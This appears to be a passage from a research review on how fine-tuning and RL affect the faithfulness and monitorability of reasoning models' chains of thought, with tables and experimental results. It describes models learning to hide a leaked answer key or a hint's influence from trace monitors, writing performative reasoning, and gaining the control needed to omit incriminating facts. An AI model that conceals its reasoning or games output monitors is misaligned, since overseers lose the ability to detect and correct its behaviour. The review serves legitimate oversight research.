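| Before training | Thinking | 0.536 | 23% | 58% |
| After training | No-think | 0.620 | 28% | 8% |
| After training | Thinking | 0.367 | 62% | 24% |

Training made the model's direct decisions much better and its decisions in thinking mode worse. It seems to have damaged thinking mode, because a model that simply ignored its reasoning and used its new direct skill should have scored close to 0.620 there too. Mendi and Bent describe the reasoning as suppressed, and found that prompting the model to reason, or starting the trace for it, lowered the score further.

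The damage may depend on model size. Qwen3-30B did slightly better in thinking mode after the same kind of training, scoring 0.562 compared with 0.494 before, on a test of only 200 items. The trained model scored 0.713 in no-think mode, and Mendi and Bent present these results as another case of degradation despite the improvement in thinking mode.

Mendi and Bent also used probes, scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), to find out when the decision forms. Before the untrained Qwen3-8B started reasoning, its activations predicted the decision only slightly better than the conversation text did (0.66 against 0.63). After the reasoning, the score was 0.98. In the trained model, the score was already 0.997 at the end of the prompt. But that probe used no-think mode, so it doesn't show whether the decision is also fixed in advance when the trained model writes a trace.

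Their reliance tests show how easily a hybrid model can seem to rely on its reasoning more than it does. Many decisions changed when they cut the untrained model's traces short, and even more changed when they replaced the missing text with filler of the same length. Both disruptions pushed the model towards its no-think habit of almost always speaking. The content of the trace still mattered modestly, because the half that remained after a cut pulled decisions back towards the original ones.

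In a separate run, Mendi and Bent kept the model's own traces in the training data but applied the loss only to the decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. This setup favours reliance on the reasoning because they kept only traces that had led to the correct decision, so the model could lower its loss by following them.

### How training the output can change the trace

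Masking stops the loss from training the trace directly, but the trace can still change. OpenAI found that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its trace can teach the model to hide bad behaviour from the monitor, so it proposed training only against monitors that read the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows two ways this can still produce traces that hide bad behaviour.

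A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise this to its traces, because the same network generates both.

The second arises because the output comes after the trace and depends on it. A safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training that rewards the output also reinforces the trace that led to it.

RL can make traces less likely to mention where an answer came from, even when nobody grades the trace. Suppose a model copies answers from a leaked key, and a grader gives 1 point to outputs that don't mention the key and 0 to those that do. The output mentions the key 80% of the time when the trace does, and 20% of the time when the trace doesn't. Traces that mention the key therefore earn 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for traces that don't. RL makes traces that leave out the key more common, and the model can go on copying from it.

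In the simplest form of RL, a response with reward R(O) changes the weights in the direction

R(O) × [∇ log P(Z | X) + ∇ log P(O | X, Z)]

where ∇ log P stands for the change in weights that would make that piece of text more likely. The reward depends only on the output O, but it multiplies the trace term too. SFT with a masked trace uses only the second term:

∇ log P(O | X, Z)

Here Z is whatever trace the example contains, and no reward favours one trace over another. The second mechanism therefore needs RL or a procedure with the same effect. For instance, a developer might sample many responses, keep those with good outputs and run SFT on them in full. That selection also favours the traces that led to good outputs. Masking the traces, as in Mendi and Bent's run, removes this effect.

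The first mechanism can operate under masked SFT, because training a model to produce a certain style of answer may also change what it writes in the trace. Li and Debnath's bank-message experiment looks like an example. The masked loss did not train the model to write bare category names inside its reasoning block, so this behavior probably spread from the answers.

Output habits that spread in this way may make the trace less informative without making the answer causally less dependent on it, because the answer can copy such a trace.

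*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also introduces two mitigations for these problems, which gave a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance over regular training. The paper tested them when training against an output monitor, so it's uncertain how much they would help with SFT on bare answers, where only the first mechanism applies.

### One model at four stages of training

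Ordinary post-training also changes how models use and report what is in their prompts. Arav Dhoot followed this through four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, taken after pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely.

Dhoot put a wrong answer in a metadata tag in the prompt. He measured how often the model gave that answer and, when it did, how often it concealed the tag's influence in its trace. He used 100 questions that the model could usually answer without the tag, with 20 attempts per question at each stage. Another language model judged the traces.

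The pretrained model followed the hint in about one attempt in ten. It had the highest concealment rate, but this was mostly an artefact. In 85% of those cases its text rambled without engaging with the tag, and in most of the others it reasoned only after answering or not at all.

After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often, the highest rate of any stage, but concealed this in only 43% of those cases, the lowest rate. About half the time, it worked out the right answer, pointed out the mismatch with the tag, and gave the hinted answer anyway. A monitor could easily have caught this bad reasoning.

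After DPO, the model followed the hint slightly less often and concealed it more than half the time. It often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its working led to the hinted answer. RL reduced hint-following to its lowest level and left concealment about the same.

Reasoning generally helped the model resist the hint, but after DPO it made almost no difference. At that stage, the trace looks most like a justification for an answer the model reached without it. Dhoot treats the result as a case study of one model family with one kind of hint. A smaller test on harder science questions gave a similar but noisier pattern.

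*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested the same family differently. At the start of the reasoning block, the researchers inserted flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. A model passes if its reasoning and answer agree with each other both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes the conclusion of at least one of them. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed.

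| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 65.9 | 61.4 | 50.9 |
| MiMo-7B | 59.3 | 60.1 | 46.3 |

SFT made little difference, and the larger drop came later. Han and colleagues attribute that drop to RL that rewards correct answers without checking whether the reasoning supports them. For Olmo, DPO is another possible cause, because it comes between the SFT and RL checkpoints and Dhoot found more concealment at that stage.

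The drop may also be less worrying than it looks, because under Han and colleagues' definition, a model fails the test if it spots the planted flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer, even when it explains the flaw openly. Across the models they tested, though, most failures occurred because the reasoning and answer disagreed, not because the insertion had no effect.

Neither study compared SFT on examples with reasoning to SFT on examples without it. Their results suggest that SFT doesn't inherently break the link between reasoning and answer, and that later training can weaken this link even when the SFT data is sound. A developer who fine-tunes a released reasoning model on stubs may therefore be starting with a model whose answers already depend only weakly on its reasoning.

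### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Even models without stub training write a lot of text that doesn't affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* measured this in nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step of a trace, the researchers used the model's activations to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The activations and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

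In 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimate was no longer changing but the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. Replacing the text at these steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. Cutting the trace at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Three language models judging only the text put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category, so a monitor would probably not recognise these steps as padding.

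The paper also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. Average agreement between activations and text fell at 32 billion parameters, rose at 14 billion and hardly changed at 7 billion. Most of the fall at 32 billion came from one benchmark.

The kind of mismatch changed more clearly. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, the share of mismatches that came from text written after the answer had settled fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share that came from confident disagreement between activations and text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. An average score could therefore stay almost level while the problem for a monitor changed considerably.

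A tester who finds padding in a fine-tuned model needs to run the same test on the original model before attributing the padding to fine-tuning. These estimates also track only the correct answer, so they provide little evidence about how a model arrives at a wrong answer or a harmful action.

### Has the task just become easier?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model better at the task. If the model can now answer without reasoning first, its answers will depend less on its reasoning traces, even though it hasn't learned to ignore or conceal anything.

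Suppose, for illustration, that editing the trace changes the answer on 20% of the questions a model can answer directly and on 90% of those it can't. Before fine-tuning, the model can answer 30% of the questions directly, and overall reliance is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69

Fine-tuning then raises the share it can answer directly to 70%:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

Measured reliance has fallen from 69% to 41%, although the model treats each type of question exactly as before.

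Jia and Mu found a link between reliance and difficulty that fits this explanation, and the link was even stronger when they planted only numerical errors. Those errors led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on harder multistep arithmetic, compared with 3.9% on school mathematics. Across the subjects in MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Questions about global facts need little working, so a model may also follow a planted error because it doesn't know the answer. If so, fine-tuning that taught it the facts would also reduce reliance.

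But more capable models don't always rely less on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested models on tracking four letters through a series of swaps between boxes. The models wrote down the full arrangement after each swap, and Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the error into the answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time. Across 25 models, those that tracked the letters more accurately followed the edited step more often, with a correlation of 0.99.

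The difference is that even the capable models Xin tested scored at chance on four or more swaps when they wrote no steps. Better models carried out the steps more accurately, so a wrong step affected them more reliably. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce a model's reliance on written steps by letting it skip them, or increase that reliance by making it better at following them.

Xin also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen3. On problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, the two versions differed by at most 0.03 at 4 billion parameters and above. This is mildly reassuring because the post-trained models' visible steps still determined their answers, even though Qwen3's post-training includes many examples with empty reasoning blocks and Xin ran these models with thinking turned off. But the result covers one artificial task on which shortcuts don't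 work, so it is weaker evidence about tasks that allow them.

The easier-task explanation could account for part of Lobo and colleagues' result. Llama relied less on its chain of thought when answering medical and commonsense questions, which may need little reasoning once a model has practised similar ones. But this explanation doesn't account for the repetitive traces or the greater sensitivity to wording. It also fits Mendi and Bent's Qwen3-8B result poorly, because that model became much better at deciding directly but did worse in thinking mode.

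A tester could separate the explanations by sorting questions by whether the fine-tuned model can answer them without a trace. If the task has just become easier, the model should rely on its trace as much as before for the questions it still can't answer directly. If it has learned to bypass its reasoning, it should rely on the trace less for those questions too, and its accuracy on them will probably fall. Twist and colleagues' masked models would suit this test because they kept most of their traces and the original models are available for comparison. The test would need filler of matching length as a control, because Qwen3-8B reacted strongly to any disruption of its trace.

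Fine-tuning may weaken oversight even if it teaches a model to do a task in its head without teaching it to hide its reasoning. The model may then also be able to do a harmful version of that task without writing anything that would alert a monitor.

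## What does a model learn from filler, swapped or templated reasoning?

A model can learn to write long traces that have nothing to do with the question and still answer correctly. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training small models to find paths through mazes, using search traces that a program can check line by line.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so everything they learned came from the mazes. Each problem describes a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The answer is a path, which counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

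The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. For a cell seven steps from the start, with the goal three cells across and four up, g is 7, h is 7 and f is 14. A* prints a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. A checking program can replay these lines, and it accepts a trace as valid only if every line obeys the rules and the search leads to the path in the answer.

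Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct traces and others on swapped traces, where each maze kept its own answer but came with the trace for a different maze. A baseline model learned from answers alone. Each training set had 500,000 mazes. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each model solved. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds can have loops and open spaces.

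| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

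Swapped traces helped about as much as correct ones on Wilson mazes. After training on random walls, they helped more than correct ones on every kind of maze, and this held when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights. But the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They usually began searching from the wrong cell or walked into a wall, so checking the trace against the maze would quickly expose the problem but reveal nothing about how the model found its path.

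Even the models that learned from correct traces sometimes reached the right answer after an invalid one. On mazes of the kind it had trained on, 98% of the Wilson model's correct answers had valid traces, compared with 81% for the random-walls model. A separate model, trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens, solved only 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and about half of those correct answers had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the validity of a trace doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is correct. But their standard is strict, because one bad line among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, even if the rest of it guided the model to the path.

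Further training with RL made the random-walls model better at solving mazes but worse at writing valid traces. Its accuracy on random walls rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Per 100 mazes, correct answers with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39, while those with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50. On its own kind of maze, the Wilson model's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and its traces stayed valid about 98% of the time. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy, still without any valid traces.

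Real training data is more likely to contain a mixture of good and irrelevant traces. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with 50,000 Wilson mazes:

| Share of traces swapped | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Valid traces among correct answers, before RL | Valid traces among correct answers, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
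| Three-quarters | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

RL improved accuracy in every case, but it made valid traces more common only when a minority of the training traces were irrelevant. The model with the fewest valid traces ended up the most accurate.

### Does this apply to pretrained language models?

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can improve accuracy without meaning what a reader would take them to mean, though they don't claim that traces never have a readable meaning. They think it is unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring and would prefer to check the model's answers and decisions independently. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that calling this text "reasoning" gives people false confidence in it. It makes an exception for tool calls, which the receiving software must be able to interpret.

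One reply is that small maze models may tell us little about pretrained language models. Pretraining includes a lot of text in which reasoning leads to a conclusion, so a pretrained model has probably learned to use relevant reasoning before fine-tuning starts. The maze models had no such pretraining, and they were also brittle. A Wilson model solved only five of 100 trivially easy grids that contained no maze.

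Valmeekam and colleagues' own test of a pretrained model supports this reply. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences:

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

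Valmeekam and colleagues consider their Qwen results largely consistent with their main result, because the model did far better after training on swapped traces than before fine-tuning, when it solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But it did worse with swapped traces than with answers alone on four of the five kinds of maze, which counts against their reading. Swapped traces also led to worse results than correct ones on all five. The model seems to have learned the task from the answers, without help from the swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen maze problems in pretraining.

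The result is still bad for monitoring. After fine-tuning, a pretrained model wrote out the search for a different maze and then solved the one it was given 98% of the time. This is the bypassing we would expect from the loss argument when traces are irrelevant, and it appeared on a task that the model could learn to do without a trace.

It is less clear why swapped traces helped the small models so much. The extra tokens may have given them more computation before the answer. Or practice on half a million searches may have taught them how mazes work in general, which the much shorter answers could not teach. Removing the trace from a model trained on swapped traces would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy held up, the benefit would have come from the training rather than from the text it writes.

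Other fine-tuning studies offer only indirect evidence. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers could teach mathematics better than human-written ones, and attributed this to the model-written traces being closer to what the trained model would write itself. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did best when its training traces led to correct answers. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain a lot of relevant reasoning, so neither study tests the effect of irrelevant reasoning.

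### Dots in place of reasoning

Earlier work had shown that meaningless text can help a model compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model from random weights to answer after a row of dots. Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three groups of digits whose sums in every position end in zero. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both positions.

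With twelve groups in the list, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing. The second task was to find matching pairs after undoing a shift that was given only at the end of the input. The best models scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with written reasoning.

Dots can help because the model runs all its layers at every dot. It can compare a different pair of groups at each dot and combine the results when it answers. But a dot, unlike a written number, doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer, so filler helps only with work that splits into parallel parts.

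The models also found it hard to learn to use the dots, even with 10 million training examples. Training on dots alone gave about 71% on a version with 14 groups, no better than training without them. The model succeeded only when it also trained on an equal share of examples with written working that listed the sum of every pair, so that it could compute each sum independently. When Pfau and colleagues instead used working in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, nothing the model learned from it carried over to the dots in eight of nine runs. A company is therefore unlikely to teach a model this kind of hidden computation by accident with a few thousand filler traces.

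### Do current models benefit from filler?

Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler after the question. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, lorem ipsum and repeating the problem worked about equally well. Other models did not benefit. On generated arithmetic problems, filler made no significant difference to GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32%.

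Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the task and the filler. Counting as filler raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on four-digit multiplication from 71% to 78% but didn't help it with multistep arithmetic. Lists of animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 91% to zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote at great length.

Studies disagree about what happens during the filler. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B gained about three and a half points even when they stopped the filler from attending to the question, so the model could not have been working on the problem during it. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do work on the problem during filler. Transplanting the stored activations at the filler from one problem to another swapped the answers, and a decoder recovered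 intermediate values from the activations with 80% to 95% accuracy. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. If a model does work on the problem during filler, a monitor that reads activations could catch computation that the text doesn't show.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler. They fine-tuned it on filler generated by Opus 4.5, applying the loss either to the whole output or to the answer alone. Accuracy rose, but just as much when the model answered without filler. RL gave a similar result. On 10,000 multiplication problems, the RL-trained model scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The training had improved the model's direct answers, and adding filler didn't help further.

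Better direct answers could matter more for monitoring than the filler itself. Neither these experiments nor the one described earlier with the filler-trained model organism tested whether the model also learned to ignore relevant traces.

A model's ability to work without written reasoning limits what it could do out of a text monitor's sight. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 correctly answers questions that take people about three minutes half the time. That task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and more capable models have come out since GPT-5.5.

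### Traces in an imposed form

Training on templated traces might give a model more control over what it writes in the trace. This could happen even if the template leaves room for real working, which may keep the link between reasoning and answer intact.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Across more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with one such instruction, the models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

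In two families of open models, larger models had more control over their chains of thought, though the effect levelled off. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. RL also reduced control, and one OLMo-3-7B model's control score fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI doesn't know why control is so low. The RL result would make sense if the reward depended only on the answer and not on the wording of the chain of thought.

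Longer traces may score lower partly because they give a model more chances to slip, and a single slip can make the whole trace fail. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, independently of one another, it will complete a 50-sentence trace without a slip 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), but a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A low score on long traces therefore doesn't show that a model would struggle to leave out one incriminating fact, which could be much easier than writing 500 sentences without a capital letter.

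A small amount of SFT can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In work for METR published in April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models on 240 examples each. The examples were the models' own reasoning traces, edited to follow an instruction in the prompt, such as writing in capitals or staying under a word limit. On a subset of OpenAI's tests, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One test instruction closely resembled one from the training data, but without it the gain was still 5.0 percentage points, down from 5.9. Nishimura-Gasparian takes the small amount of training needed as a sign that the models already had the ability.

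Developers probably won't train models directly to control their reasoning, as Nishimura-Gasparian acknowledges, but control may rise as a side effect of other training. In OpenAI's models, it rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI apparently isn't sure why. A company that fine-tunes a released reasoning model on templated traces is also applying SFT after the developer's RL, so it could restore some of the control that RL removed.

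Ordinary templated data might not have the same effect as METR's data. In METR's examples, the prompt includes an instruction to use the unusual form, so the model practises following instructions about its reasoning. If every trace opens with "Okay," without an instruction to do so, the model may learn only that habit. Researchers could check this by running OpenAI's tests before and after fine-tuning a model on a fixed template.

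### Why control could make monitoring harder

Monitoring works partly because models write down incriminating facts that they could have left out. A model that can shape its trace and still solve the problem could more easily omit those facts if a prompt, a goal or pressure in training gave it a reason to.

Control over style matters much less than control over content, since a trace in capital letters is as easy to monitor as any other. Following a style instruction may also prevent the model from reasoning. When told to write "meow" between words, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B complied but wrote nothing coherent. A model that did this on a task that needs written working would probably fail, and its trace would look obviously strange to a monitor.

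Neither OpenAI's study nor METR's measured whether more control makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Scoring monitors with g-mean² before and after METR's fine-tuning would test this directly.

A model's low control over its reasoning traces is only a partial safeguard, because training can teach it to write irrelevant traces without that control, as it did with the maze models.

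## What does a model learn from reasoning written to fit a known answer?

Training on reasoning written to fit a known answer can make a model much worse at hard mathematics. The model also states answers earlier in its own reasoning. It is less clear whether its answers stop depending on that reasoning.

### Explaining after the answer or before it

Two kinds of training example are easy to confuse here. In answer-first training, the explanation follows the answer. For 17 × 24, the model would learn to write "408, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68." The probability of this response is

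P(O | X) × P(Z | X, O)

The model writes the answer before the explanation, so the factor for the answer doesn't contain Z, and the answer's causal reliance on the explanation is zero by construction. If the output is an action, a monitor gets the explanation too late to prevent it.

In the other kind of example, the trace comes before the answer, so the model's answer can depend on it. The risk is in the trace itself, because its writer knew the answer and produced the trace from P(Z | X, O), while the model will have to write its own without the answer, from P(Z | X).

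Both practices are older than reasoning models. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites datasets from 2018 and 2019 in which people wrote an explanation for each answer, and distinguishes models that explain before answering from models that explain afterwards. Human explanations are expensive, so later methods had models write them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning had led to a correct answer. This left the model nothing to learn from on the questions it got wrong. For those, *STaR* put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for reasoning that led to it, then deleted the answer so that the training example looked as if the model had solved the problem unaided. The paper calls this step rationalisation, and it made the model improve faster.

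Training a model to answer before it explains can also raise accuracy. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) fine-tuned three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, with explanations from a larger model. For every model and question set, accuracy was higher when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA without explanations, 67.2% with explanations before the answer and 70.9% with explanations after it. Shuffling the words of the explanations that came after the answer made little difference, and GPT-2 still scored 69.6%. The models therefore learned something about the task from the explanations that they could use without reasoning, so a rise in accuracy after training on explanations doesn't show that a model reasons with them.

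Shuffled explanations placed before the answer cut GPT-2's score to 34.6% and Gemma-2B's score on QuaRel to 20.5%. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would give about 50%. The models probably often failed to produce a usable answer, so the low scores may not show strong reliance on the explanation.

### Measuring how much a trace depends on the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the now common practice of having a model write the reasoning for an existing question and answer. It uses three measures of how much the answer has shaped the reasoning.

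Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the trace. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. For a trace of T tokens, the score is

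(1/T) × Σ_t [H(next token | X, trace so far) − H(next token | X, O, trace so far)]

Suppose a model is equally likely to start the multiplication by splitting 24 or by rounding 17, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the model always splits 24 when given the answer, the entropy falls to zero and this token adds 1 bit to the sum, so a trace can score highly without containing any words from the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer. Let s be the average surprise per token of the answer given only the question, and s′ the surprise given the question and the trace. The score is

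(s − s′) / s

with negative values set to zero. If the trace reduces the surprise from 2 bits to 0.5, the score is 0.75. Honest working that arrives at 408 will score highly too, because the answer is obvious by the last line. Peng and colleagues therefore scale the trajectory and probabilistic scores against reference traces, including some written without the answer and some that simply repeat the answer.

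### Telling the writer to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to tell the writer not to give the answer away. They used questions people had asked chatbots. Qwen3-Max wrote the reference answers, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the traces. Higher scores in the table mean more dependence on the answer.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
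|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

With the strongest instruction to hide the answer, word overlap fell by 3.3% but dependence at each step rose by 10.9%. Someone who checked the traces only for leaked words would have concluded that the instruction had helped.

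Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop. In their comparison, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. This is only an analogy, since they don't look for the answer inside the network. A simpler possible explanation is that a writer that must not say 408 has to choose words that avoid it, and those choices are harder to predict for a model that doesn't know the number.

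In their alternative, the model first writes a skeleton, so that it has something other than the answer to follow. The skeleton is a list of steps, each with one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description without any values. For example, a step could be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. All three scores fell substantially, even though the model can see the answer at both stages. In a further version, Peng and colleagues fine-tune a teacher to write in this format, then train the model they want to improve on the teacher's skeletons and traces.

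### What the trained models could do

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on traces for 100,000 such questions. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on ArenaHard (open-ended requests), MultiChallenge (long conversations), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics).

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
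| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary, answer visible | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Peng and colleagues report that the version with a fine-tuned teacher beats the hiding instructions by up to 10 points. Gaps that large appear only on AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, where the method reduced the damage to Qwen3-8B but still left it 26 points below its score before training.

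The fall on AIME cannot be due entirely to the writer's knowledge of the answer, either. The training questions contained little competition-level mathematics, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and the traces came from an instruction-tuned model rather than a reasoning model. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, traces written without the answer gave 45.2, only 1.2 points more than the 44.0 from ordinary answer-visible traces. Skeleton traces gave 48.2, higher than even the traces written without the answer, so their advantage must come partly from something other than weakening the answer's influence.

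These results are all benchmark scores. Peng and colleagues measured how much the training traces depended on the known answer, but did not measure whether the trained models' answers depended on the reasoning those models wrote.

### The same writer, with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect much better in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only the traces that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

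| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so training on the answer-directed traces caused nearly all of the gap on that test. There was no gap on the easiest problems. The answer-directed traces were shorter, but that doesn't explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the other traces to matching lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%.

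The instruction caused most of the drop in accuracy. With the answer still visible, asking the writer to derive the solution before stating the answer brought MATH-500 accuracy back up to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions brought it to 93.7% and 94.3%. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' result. "Don't reveal the answer until the end" sounds a lot like "derive first", but it asks the writer to conceal the answer rather than derive it. The material also differs, since a mathematics problem has a short answer that one can derive, whereas an answer to an everyday chatbot request may run to several paragraphs and have no derivation.

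STaR's success with rationalisation is easier to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results. Zelikman and colleagues used rationalisation only on questions that a fairly weak model had failed, which would otherwise have provided no training examples. Lee and colleagues used it on every problem, with a model that could already solve most of them.

Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. That fits with Twist and colleagues' chemistry results, where most models did well after training on traces that GPT-5-mini wrote when given the answer.

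### What changes in the traces

Lee and colleagues counted how often a trace gives the final answer within its first fifth. In the training data, this happened in 47.4% of the answer-directed traces and 26.6% of the others. The fine-tuned models differed in the same way. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the model trained on answer-directed traces stated its answer early in 48.7% of responses, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on the others. The gap was 9.4 percentage points on the problems that both models and the original Qwen3-8B solved.

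Longer traces may explain part of this, because the model trained on answer-directed traces wrote about 29% more at test time. An answer that first appears at token 220 is outside the first fifth of a 1,000-token trace but inside the first fifth of a 1,290-token one. Even the original model stated its answer early in 38.7% of cases, so an early answer doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is only a justification.

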